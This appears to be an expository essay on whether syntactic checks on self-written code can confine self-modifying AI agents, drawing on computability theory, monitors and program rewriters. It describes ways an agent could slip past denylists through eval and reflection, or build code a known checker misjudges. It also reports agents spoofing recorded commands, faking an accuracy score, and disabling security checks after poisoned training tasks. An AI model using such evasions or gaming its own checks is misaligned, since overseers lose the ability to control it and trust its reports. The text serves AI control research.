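# Can syntactic checks on the code an agent writes confine a self-modifying agent?

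## What it means to check the code of an agent that rewrites itself

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that can change the program that runs it and then run as the changed version. Most consist of a large language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. A model that can write software can also write new versions of its own harness, and some research systems do this for dozens of rounds. The people who set limits on the first version then need some reason to think that later versions still stay within them.

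One proposed safeguard inspects each piece of new code before it runs and rejects it if it contains forbidden constructs, such as a call to a function that deletes files. This is a syntactic check, meaning that it examines only the program's text or parsed structure. Whether such a check can hold an agent to a fixed limit depends largely on the limit and on whether the agent is under pressure to evade the check.

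### The parts an agent can edit

A harness can be very small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent named Ark whose control loop takes 18 lines of Python. The loop prompts the model to choose a tool, runs that tool, stores the output in memory and repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Ark has 1,471 lines in 13 files. Another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote almost all of it, and Valente reviewed the result. In a self-edit, an agent does similar work on its own harness, tools or stored instructions, often with no human reviewer.

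Production harnesses contain more. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including planning, memory, tools, stored instructions, the sandbox around the agent's code, and the permission rules that determine which actions need a user's approval. The sandbox and permission rules limit what the agent can do, so an agent with write access to its whole harness can change its own limits.

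Other designs let the agent change the model's weights as well. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides what can change in an agent into four parts: model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and workflows. A syntactic check applies only to the parts that are code. A weight update replaces one set of numbers with another and contains no construct that a list could forbid, so the question of whether syntactic checks can confine an agent concerns its harness and tool code, with the weights held fixed.

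Stored instructions fit badly into this division. They are written in plain language, their grammar does not determine what the model will do, and an agent can change its behaviour by rewriting them without changing any code. They also constrain the agent only weakly. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, tested an agent whose instruction file opened with a rule against finishing a task with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar code repository, the number of runs that stopped without verification rose from three (15%) to six (30%). The rise may be noise, but the rule clearly did not prevent the agent from stopping without verification.

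### One self-edit, from proposal to execution

Shah and Kathrotia describe self-improvement as a loop of four stages: diagnose failures, propose an edit, validate it, deploy it. In their experiment the starting harness was 142 lines of Python with a limit of 12 turns per task. One proposed edit raised the limit to 18. Accuracy on the development tasks jumped, but accuracy on the validation tasks fell and token use broke the budget, so the validation stage rejected the edit. Another edit blocked the agent from exiting unless it had changed something, the changed files compiled and a test run succeeded. That one passed, and became part of the harness. (A second model wrote these edits. In other systems the agent's own model does, and the stages are the same.)

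Validation of this sort measures whether an edit helps, not whether it is permissible. Chen and colleagues separate these questions in their formal model, with one quantity for a candidate's usefulness and another for the safety evidence it needs before it becomes part of the agent. A syntactic check can supply some of that evidence, as can other mechanisms applied at different points before the edit runs.

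An agent's code can first be checked as text, before it runs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), a language model writes small control programs, and 29 checks inspect the structure of each program without running it. Six concern security, such as imports and file access, and others look for bugs such as an unguarded division.

The next stage is loading, when the harness turns the text into something it can run. In *L3M* (2026), an agent adds to its own tools by writing programs in Lean, a language with a strict type system, and the harness inspects each program as it loads it. Processing Lean source can itself run code, and a later rejection could not undo the effects, so the harness examines the program's structure first. The type checker then rejects, for example, a program that fetches a web address without declaring that it uses the network. *LACUNA* (2026) similarly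 relies on an ordinary compiler, running a model-written snippet only if the compiler can resolve every name in it and the types fit.

A check can also run each time the agent acts. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), whenever the coding agent tries to read or change a file, a guard works out where the path really leads and refuses any location outside the project's root folder. Finally, the operating system can enforce a limit at the boundary of the process, whatever code runs inside. Gertler and colleagues cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can sandbox its shell commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

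A check on the program's text can examine all of the code, including branches that may never run, but not the values that variables will take. A guard on each action can inspect the actual file path but not what the program will do next. Code can also change between the check and the run. To catch such changes in tools, the design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) stores a fingerprint of each tool's code at registration, recomputes it at every call and aborts on a mismatch. The design also requires new code to pass structural checks and then a deliberately hostile test run in an isolated process with no network.

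### What a syntax tree contains

A structural check starts by parsing the code into a syntax tree, a nested description of which construct contains which. Take a harmless program of one line:

```python
note = fetch("todo")
```

Python's own parser turns it into this tree, in the notation of the Python documentation's *ast* page:

```
Module(
    body=[
        Assign(
            targets=[
                Name(id='note', ctx=Store())],
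            value=Call(
                func=Name(id='fetch', ctx=Load()),
                args=[
                    Constant(value='todo')]))])
```

This is a module whose body is a single assignment. The target is the name `note`, marked `Store` because the line gives it a value. The value is a call. The function called is the name `fetch`, marked `Load` because the line looks it up, and its only argument is a constant string.

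A denylist forbids the constructs it lists and allows everything else, while an allowlist permits only the constructs it lists. Suppose a denylist of names contains only `send`. The check walks the tree, finds the names `note` and `fetch`, and accepts the program because neither is on the list. An allowlist containing only `note` would reject the same program because `fetch` is not on it. Constructs the list's author didn't think of pass a denylist but fail an allowlist.

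Both lists match names by their spelling. The tree records that the line calls something named `fetch`, but what `fetch` does depends on a definition that may be in another file and on what the name refers to when the line runs. If a programmer named a function that adds numbers `send`, the denylist would reject it. Something similar happened in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, where one security check kept issuing warnings because it did not recognise names from nested helper functions.

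A program's semantic properties describe what it does when it runs, however it is written. Most limits that people care about are semantic. For example, they want to stop data from leaving the machine, whether or not the code contains the word `send`. A sound check never accepts a program that breaks a rule, though it may reject some that keep it. A complete check never rejects a program that keeps the rule. No algorithm can give exact answers about program behaviour in general, so automated analysis has to approximate. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) points out that, with the right approximations, such analysis can cover all possible executions, which testing cannot do.

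*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives a simple syntactic check for whether a program keeps no information from one call to the next. A procedure in the language ALGOL has this property if it has no persistent variables of its own and refers to no global ones, which anyone can verify by reading its code. The check is sound but incomplete, since it also rejects a procedure that reads a global constant and stores nothing. It shows that syntax can settle a semantic question when the language gives its constructs a dependable meaning.

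Other semantic properties are almost invisible in the syntax. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a two-line edit that overwrites a measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 before the harness saves it. Nothing in the edit would appear on a sensible denylist. Wang, Zhang and Shao also planted pairs of edits in recorded harness changes, one honest and one tampering, at the same location and with the same apparent purpose. A classifier that used only surface word features told them apart with 56.2% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for guessing and 90.4% for the language model Claude Opus 5. The pairs were designed to have few surface cues, and a statistical classifier is not a list of forbidden constructs, so the result provides little evidence about limits such as "no network calls". It does suggest that word-level checks are poorly suited to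 detecting dishonest scorekeeping.

### Confinement and the trusted base

Lampson's confinement problem is how to constrain a running program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. Files and messages are the obvious routes for a leak, but Lampson also named covert channels, which are not intended for information transfer, such as a program's effect on system load. For a self-modifying agent, confinement has a broader sense, which is that every later version stays within limits that someone fixed at the start.

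Lampson's remark that "being confined is not an intrinsic property of a program" applies directly here. Confinement is a constraint that something else imposes when the program runs. A syntactic check is instead meant to show from the program's text that the program would stay within the limit without anything enforcing it.

The trusted base of a limit is the set of components that must work correctly for the limit to hold. Lampson could not confine the supervisor (roughly, the operating system), so its users had to trust it. For a syntactic check, the trusted base includes the parser, the list, the component that refuses to run rejected code, and the language implementation that determines what accepted code does. The agent must not be able to edit any of these. Shah and Kathrotia require the same of harnesses in general, saying that the editable part must never control its own permissions,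 grading or audit logs. The path guard in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* is harness code, so it would restrict a self-modifying version of that agent only as long as the agent could not rewrite it.

### Mistakes and opposition

An agent can break a limit by accident. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a test of 105 programming tasks in C and C++, the best pairing of agent and model produced a correct and secure solution 23.8% of the time. An agent that makes errors like these isn't trying to evade the check, so a denylist of common dangerous calls will catch some of them, which makes it useful even if it misses others.

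An agent can also deliberately write code that passes the check but does what the check was meant to prevent. Catching the common cases then does little to confine the agent, because it needs only one gap. Agents have done something similar with execution records. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests of July 2026, which found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from the commands that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigation evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale.

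The value of an unsound check depends on which of the two threats applies. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* says that practical tools for analysing whole programs make deliberate exceptions, typically for reflection (language features that let a running program inspect and access its own parts, or find them by names computed at run time). It reports no known realistic tool without some such exception. A bug finder that makes these exceptions misses a few bugs, but an agent working against the check would have a strong reason to use the very features it exempts.

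A check can face opposition even from a model with no bad intentions. A self-improvement loop keeps whichever candidate scores best, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that this selection amplifies any shortcut the test environment leaves open. If a check rejects ninety harmful candidates but accepts the next one, and that one scores well, the loop keeps it and builds on it. Outsiders can also supply the bad intent. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks on later, clean tasks. A check that has to last through many rounds of self-editing should probably meet the harder standard even when nobody suspects the model.

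### Four example rules

How far a check can go depends on the rule, and these four differ a lot:

- R1: the edit changes only files in the agent's own folder.
- R2: the new version never writes outside its workspace.
- R3: the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist.
- R4: the new version eventually finishes every task.

The agent's own folder holds the editable part of its harness. The workspace is the wider area of the disk where the agent may write. It includes the agent's own folder, since otherwise R2 would forbid any further self-edits. The grading scripts, logs and permission settings are outside the workspace.

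R1 concerns the edit, not the behaviour of the resulting program. A check can therefore decide whether an edit complies from the list of changed files, provided that it resolves each path to its actual location. But R1 guarantees little by itself, because a one-line change inside the folder can produce a version that writes anywhere the operating system allows. The protection R1 gives also depends on which files people leave in the folder. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. If those files were in the agent's own folder, all three edits would comply with R1.

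R2 covers everything the new version might do on any task it might meet. It is a safety property, a rule that some bad event never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. Here the bad event is a forbidden write, which a monitor that checks each write can detect without analysing the program.

R3 has no such moment. It compares what the agent does with what it would have done if there were no held-out tests, which evaluators keep from the agent and use to measure it. An agent that worked out an answer and an agent that found it in a leaked test file may hand in identical work. Lampson made the related point that a program that leaks generally leaves no indication, whereas one that fails to perform as advertised leaves its user with wrong outputs as evidence.

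R4 has the opposite difficulty from R2. However long an agent has been running, it might still finish, so watching it run can't prove that it has violated R4. Ark's loop avoids endless runs by stopping after a maximum number of rounds and returning an error. This guarantees a limit on rounds, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the agent finishes the task.

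## What computability theory rules out, and what it leaves open

A monitor can enforce R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace) by stopping a forbidden write as it happens. A syntactic check must determine before the code runs, from its text alone, whether R2 will hold on every task the new version might meet. Computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer, limits what such checks can do. People often overstate this limit so much that every check on an agent's code would seem pointless.

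### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, now called Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. The theorem is about the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, with no output where the program runs forever. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property.

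The theorem applies only under certain conditions. The programs must come from a Turing-complete language (one that can express every computation, as nearly all general-purpose languages can), with no limit on memory. The algorithm must finish on every program and be right about all of them. The property must depend only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that whether a program's description has at most 100 states is a structural question, which an algorithm can decide. R1 is also structural, because it concerns which files an edit changes, so the theorem does not apply to it.

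The theorem applies directly to R4 (the new version eventually finishes every task). It applies less directly to R2, which depends on more than the function a program computes. Two programs can return the same answers while one of them also writes to a forbidden folder. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) handles such rules with a model in which a running program records each security-relevant event on a separate tape, and a policy can prohibit certain events. One of its example policies, which is close to R2, forbids a program from ever writing to the first 512 cells of its storage, which stand for the boot sector of a disk.

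### The halting reduction

For R2 a direct proof is short enough to give in full. It relies on the halting problem: given a program p and an input x, does p eventually stop when it runs on x? Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every p and x. Now suppose that someone had a perfect checker for R2, which always finishes, accepts every program that never writes outside the workspace, and rejects every program that can. From p and x, build a new program q with two steps:

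```
1. Simulate p on x, entirely in memory.
2. Write a file outside the workspace.
```

Program q reaches step 2 only if the simulation ends. Therefore:

q breaks R2 ⇔ p halts on x ⇔ the checker rejects q

To learn whether p halts on x, one could mechanically build q and give it to the checker, without ever running q. This would solve the halting problem, so the perfect checker can't exist. The proof also works if step 2 sends data over the network or performs any other forbidden act, but it requires the simulation to be harmless. If p could write to the real disk during step 1, q might break R2 without p ever halting, and the checker's verdict would no longer show whether p halts.

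The forbidden write in q appears explicitly at step 2, so a check that rejects every program containing such a write would catch it. The check is wrong to reject q only when p runs forever, because q then never reaches step 2 and does no harm.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. He defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He then supposed that a detector could examine the text of any program and always report correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen imagined a program that runs this detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector clears it and leaves them alone if the detector flags it. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

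The halting reduction shows that every checker misjudges some program. Cohen's construction produces a specific program that a given checker misjudges. An agent that can obtain a copy of the checker it has to pass could use this construction to write such a program.

Cohen's construction forces a detector into an error, but the detector's designer can still choose which kind. A detector that is allowed to err only by flagging harmless programs will flag Cohen's program, which then infects nothing, so the error is a false alarm.

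Cohen used the same trick to show that no general test can decide whether two versions of a program behave alike. Each version calls a supposed equivalence tester, and the two act differently exactly when the tester outputs that they are the same. So no general test can confirm that a self-edit presented as tidying leaves behaviour unchanged. R3 (the new version behaves as it would if the held-out tests did not exist) also compares two behaviours, so it faces the same difficulty.

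Cohen also saw a problem in defining a virus, which arises before any attempt to detect one. His definition covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself and, arguably, a self-modifying agent that installs its own successor. The act is the same whether it is legitimate or malicious. R2 avoids this problem because it separates permitted writes from forbidden ones by location, which can be specified precisely.

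### Checks that err on the safe side

The proofs rule out a check that is sound, complete, certain to finish and applicable to every program. Checks do exist if any one of these requirements is dropped, though some are useless, such as a check that is sound only because it rejects every program.

Useful sound checks rely on conservative approximation, which means rejecting a program unless the check can establish that it keeps the rule. Suppose that `save` is the only operation in some language that writes to disk. A check could accept a program only if every call to `save` names a fixed path inside the workspace. This is sound for R2, and it would reject the following harmless code, where `tasks` is an ordinary list:

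```python
if len(tasks) < 0:
    save(report, "/shared/report")
```

The check rejects a program that would write outside the workspace folder only if a list had negative length, which never happens. It also rejects a program that builds a proper path from the workspace folder and today's date. A more elaborate check could follow how the program assembles the path and accept that program too. Any sound check that always finishes can be improved further. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many programs, its author could list those as exceptions and have a perfect check, which is impossible. Every such check therefore rejects infinitely many good programs, and its practical value depends on how many of the edits an agent needs are among them.

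Another option is to restrict the language. If every loop has to fix its number of repetitions before it starts, and functions can't call themselves, then every program finishes and R4 holds by construction. But some programs that always finish have no equivalent in such a language, including an interpreter for the language itself. An agent written wholly in the language therefore could not run arbitrary new versions of itself, and something outside the agent would have to load them.

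One can also weaken the rule by adding a time limit. Whether a program ever writes outside the workspace is undecidable, but a checker can decide whether it does so in its first million steps by simulating them. In principle, the checker can do this for every possible input, because a program can read at most a million symbols in a million steps, so the number of cases is finite, though enormous. Hamlen and colleagues count time-limited simulation as static analysis, provided that it always ends with a yes or a no. The weaker rule protects little unless something also stops the program at the limit, since the program could obey the rule for a million steps and then write anywhere.

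### A missing name does not show a missing act

A conservative check rejects a program unless it can rule out the forbidden act, whereas a denylist accepts any program in which it finds no forbidden name. A denylist is safe only if every way of performing the act requires a listed name in the program's text. In the `save` example, this was true by assumption.

In Python and many other languages, a program can run code that does not appear in its source. Run-time evaluation lets a program run a string as code, and the string may come from a file, the network or the program's own calculations. Before the run, the syntax tree contains a call to the evaluator and an expression for its argument, but it may not contain the code that the evaluator will run. Reflection has a similar effect, since a program that computes a function's name need not contain that name anywhere in its source. *Abstract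 Self Modifying Machines* (Godfroy, 2014) classes programs that use such an evaluation function as self-modifying and gives Python as the example.

For many programs the checker could work out what the string will be, but in general this is undecidable. A small change to the earlier proof shows why. If step 2 of q sets the string to a forbidden name, a checker that always predicted the string would decide halting. The checker must therefore either reject every evaluation and every computed lookup that it can't resolve, or let some through unexamined. Rejecting them all is sound, but it excludes a lot of ordinary code. *In Defense of Soundiness* reported that practical analysis tools generally let some through.

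Adding the evaluator and the reflective functions to the denylist helps, and it makes the check sound if the list then covers every route to the forbidden act. To confirm that it does, whoever writes the list has to know the whole language and every library the code can reach, and a single omission makes the check unsound. A denylist can be sound for a small language with no reflection and a short, complete inventory of operations that affect the outside world, but few agents write their harnesses in such a language.

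Cohen described a command, similar to a crude denylist, that refuses to run any file beginning with the identifying line of one known virus. It stops that virus but not a copy with a different first line. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, takes the theory as a reason to redefine the problem and "aim for solutions that work well in practice". That advice is sensible for viruses already in circulation, but less reassuring when the code is written by an agent under pressure to get past the check.

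### What self-modification adds

Self-modification does not make programs more powerful in general. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey, 2009) gives such programs a formal semantics and shows how to rewrite them constructively as programs that never modify themselves. Some such translation must exist, because a fixed interpreter can hold the changing code as data and run its current version. A perfect check was already impossible for fixed programs, so in this sense self-modification does not make the problem worse.

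Self-modification deprives a syntactic check of a fixed text to analyse. Bonfante and his co-authors studied self-modification because malware uses it to hide its real code, which makes a signature hard to define. Rewriting the program as an interpreter with data would not help a syntactic check much, because the interpreter's text stays the same whatever the data makes it do. The problem is harder still with a language-model agent, because the text of its next version depends on the model's output and the tasks the agent meets, so the current harness code does not determine it.

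The remedy is to check the code again at every edit. Each version is a fixed text while it runs, so a check can treat it like any other program, as long as no other code can run and the new version doesn't start until it passes. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts before the check finishes, uncertified code runs in the meantime.

Checking each version is enough for R2. By induction, every later version keeps the rule if the first version keeps it, the check is sound, and only code that passes the check runs. The proof doesn't require predicting what the agent will become.

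R4 does not carry over in the same way, because self-modification can add power in a restricted language. Suppose every version is written in the language in which all programs finish. Each version could run a fixed number of steps of a longer computation, write a successor that contains the intermediate result, and stop. Every version finishes, but the chain can simulate any program, including one that never halts. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, found an early instance in a weak flowchart-like model of programs. An algorithm could convert self-modifying programs into fixed ones, but certain programs that grow had no fixed equivalent within the model.

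Gumbau Mezquita argues for a much stronger conclusion, that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that, for certain rules and properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether one step leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof is sound, and amounts to Rice's theorem applied to a new property. Gumbau Mezquita infers the conclusion about certification from a corollary that extends this result to programs already known to be safe.

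The paper's own example contradicts this corollary. There the property is that a program finishes on every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that finishes on no input except possibly 0. If a program is known to have the property, then we also know that the step destroys it. Whether the current version has the property in the first place is undecidable. A system can also behave differently at every step and still be certified to keep R2 forever, if every version comes from a language with no means of writing outside the workspace. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar concession, that the theorem may not apply if self-modification has to use a small, fixed set of permitted transformations.

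### The containment argument and its replies

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the best-known use of these ideas in the debate about AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021, preprint 2016). They define the harming problem as deciding whether running a program R on an input D, which stands for the state of the world, will harm humans. They prove it undecidable with the construction used above for R2, a program that simulates an arbitrary computation and then performs a harmful act. They then assume that a superintelligence, being arbitrarily complex, must be able to simulate any computation and could receive any input, and conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

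Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem depends on how they define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The last clause requires completeness. Without it, the theorem no longer applies, because a strategy could block every program whose safety it had not established. They also consider approximate checks, and say that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. If a check is sound, though, all of its errors can be false alarms. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan also worried that an operator might be unable to tell whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped. A deadline deals with that if the system treats a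 missing verdict as a rejection.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts the theorem but observes that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. An AI system could also be built so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. The response adds that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

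Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and is of no use for a superintelligence, because its programmers would write it in a Turing-complete language and give it the state of the world as input. The point about languages is weak, because developers wrote the operating-system kernel seL4 mostly in C, a general-purpose language, and proved properties of it. The point about inputs is stronger, at least for a rule like "do not harm humans", which nobody knows how to state as a condition on a program and which depends on how the whole world responds. R2 mentions only file paths, so checking it requires no model of the world beyond the disk.

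Anyone who can choose which programs to run can refuse those that come without a proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes this for advanced AI in general, letting an AI write the code and the proof but not the proof-checker. Undecidability does not prevent this, because the checker only has to verify proofs, not find them, and it rejects any program that arrives without one.

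Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies a given test of its outputs. But from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, one can build infinitely many systems that also have it. They want alignment to come from such an architecture, and they also require the system to always reach a final state in a finite number of steps. They are mainly concerned with loops, because software can cut off a language model's answer after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may still never stop.

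Guaranteed halting is not enough to make alignment decidable in general, although the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests that it is. Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable, other properties, including alignment, become decidable too. Given any program p and input x, however, we can write a program that takes a number n, simulates p on x for n steps, performs a forbidden act if p has halted by then, and otherwise stops. This program halts on every input, but some input triggers the forbidden act exactly when p halts on x. Deciding R2 for programs that always halt is therefore as hard as the halting problem. Their worked example avoids this problem because it also limits the inputs. A neural network with L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. They acknowledge that this is intractable, and prefer to test each output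 as the system produces it and replace any bad one with a safe default.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. A checker can decide a property of one fixed finite system, though this sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. No algorithm can decide the property across all finite systems, and self-modification might produce any of them next. This would be a strong objection to certifying all future versions in advance. It has less force against building from proven components, because each new version has to qualify before it runs and nobody has to check versions that never arise.

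Applying this to today's self-modifying agents is difficult because they have a neural network at their centre. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the difficulty, and expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. For R2, a proof can avoid this problem by treating the model's output as arbitrary input and showing that the harness still writes only inside the workspace. That approach doesn't work for R3, because whether an agent exploits a leaked test file depends on what the model does with it.

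## Which rules each kind of mechanism can enforce

The halting reduction rules out an exact check of R2 (the new version never writes outside its workspace) before the program runs. Other mechanisms act while the program runs, or change it beforehand so that it can't break the rule. Hamlen and colleagues compared all three approaches in a single model and proved that the last two can each exactly enforce some rules that no check before the run can.

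In this model, a run of a program is a sequence of events, and a policy is any condition that some programs satisfy and others don't. Many policies are defined by a test on single runs, and a program satisfies such a policy if every run it could produce passes. For the boot-sector policy, a run passes if it contains no write to the first 512 cells of storage. Programs in the model can simulate other programs, so the results also cover code that a program generates while running.

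### Static analysis, monitors and rewriters

Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. To enforce a policy exactly, the analysis must finish on every program, accept those that satisfy the policy and reject the rest. The policies it can enforce exactly are therefore the decidable properties of programs. The boot-sector policy is not decidable, for the same reason as R2.

An execution monitor runs alongside the program and intervenes when the next event would break the policy. To enforce the boot-sector policy, it intercepts each write, reads the cell number and stops the program if the write is to a protected cell. It doesn't have to determine in advance whether the program will ever attempt such a write, which is undecidable.

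Monitors can enforce only policies whose violations a systematic search could confirm. For the boot-sector policy, the search would try every input for more and more steps, halting if it found a forbidden write. It would run forever on a program that complies. Properties of this kind are called co-recursively enumerable. Formally, a policy P belongs to the class if some procedure V behaves as follows on every program M:

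V halts on M ⇔ M violates P

Every decidable property is in this class too, since a monitor that can read the program's text could run the static analysis as the program loads. Static analysis still has practical advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds problems before the program starts, whereas a monitor may have to undo a half-finished computation.

A program rewriter transforms each program before it runs. The transformation R must always finish, and it must meet two conditions for every program M:

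1. R(M) satisfies P.
2. If M already satisfies P, then R(M) is equivalent to M.

A rewriter can enforce the boot-sector policy by inserting a test before every step, in effect building the monitor into the program. Software fault isolation, which inserts such tests into machine code, is a practical example. But rewriters can also enforce policies that no monitor can, such as Hamlen and colleagues' secret-file policy. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence should stay secret from untrusted programs that can list the folder's contents. A program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there.

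A monitor would have to compare the actual run with a run in which the secret file is missing. Running two copies side by side doesn't solve this, because equivalent runs need not match step for step, and the monitor might wait forever without determining whether the slower copy will catch up. A rewriter avoids the comparison by changing the listing operation to leave out the file. This prevents any program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behavior of programs that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind of program it was given.

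The policies a rewriter can enforce depend on which programs count as equivalent. If only identical programs do, rewriting can't enforce anything that static analysis can't, because one could decide the policy by rewriting a program and checking whether it changed. Under a looser definition, where programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program halts on at least one input. The set of policies that rewriters can enforce under this looser definition also doesn't match any level of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems.

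### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), had already proved a limit on monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before a violation. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property. The proof relies on three things that a monitor can't do:

- It can't observe other runs, so each run must pass or fail the test on its own.
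- It can't see the future. If the run so far fails the test, the monitor has to stop it, because the program might end there. A policy under which a later event could repair the failure is therefore out of reach.
- It can't wait forever, so every failing run must already fail after finitely many steps.

Write P̂(σ) for "run σ passes the test". The last two requirements are then:

¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τσ), for every finite run τ and every continuation σ

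¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ¬P̂(τ), for some finite beginning τ of σ

Access control meets all of these requirements, because each violation is a specific forbidden operation. Availability, meaning that nobody waits forever for a resource, fails because any wait so far might still end. Information flow fails the first requirement, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show.

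A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading any file. The monitor needs two states, one that allows everything until the first file read and one that blocks all sends after it. This stops the program from sending out file contents, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the files.

### Safety properties that monitors cannot enforce

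Schneider's theorem doesn't imply that every safety property has a monitor, and he gave a counterexample involving time. Later work added the requirement that the monitor can compute its test on any finite run, which gives exactly the co-recursively enumerable properties. Researchers took this to be the exact class of policies that monitors can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues showed in 2006 that this class is too large, for two reasons.

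A monitor may break a policy by intervening to enforce it. For example, a monitor that can only terminate the program can't enforce the rule that the program never terminates, even though that rule is a safety property.

The other is that a monitor may recognise a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The rule is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. To prevent a violation, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program could ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. It can easily detect a later use, but by then a second program may have the resource. Checking at the announcement and checking at the later use would reject the same programs, so the older definition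 counted the rule as enforceable.

Hamlen and colleagues' corrected class contains the policies that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by a rewriter. The conditions for enforcement by a rewriter apply to the program and its built-in monitor together, so a monitor no longer counts as enforcing a policy if it violates the policy itself or acts too late to prevent a violation.

Schneider's counterexample was a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A violation shows at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe,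 such as clock ticks. They proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violation occurs at an action that the monitor can prevent.
- An algorithm can decide which finite histories could still belong to a compliant run.
- Doing nothing complies.

Two of the paper's examples show the difference. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when the clock passes the deadline, and stopping the program won't produce the delivery.

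### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor that can do more than stop the program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can simulate a series of actions and perform them only once the series turns out to be legal. Databases handle transactions similarly.

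A rule might require any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because an audit might still come however long the program has run without one. An edit automaton enforces the rule by withholding every action until the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the program's actions take effect.

This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the automaton can release the withheld actions each time the run so far is legal. Every safety property is a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce everything that simpler monitors can, provided that an algorithm can test whether a finite run is legal and that doing nothing is legal. Termination, the rule that every run must end, is not a renewal property.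 Every finite beginning of an endless run is a run that ended, so an endless run has infinitely many legal beginnings and still breaks the rule.

Withholding an action works only if the program doesn't need a response to it from something outside the monitor's control. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. If the program's next step depends on the reply, the monitor has to send the email and can't take it back later.

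*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar technique to coding agents. It runs each shell command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system and traces the command's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. If the policy permits everything the command has done, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them.

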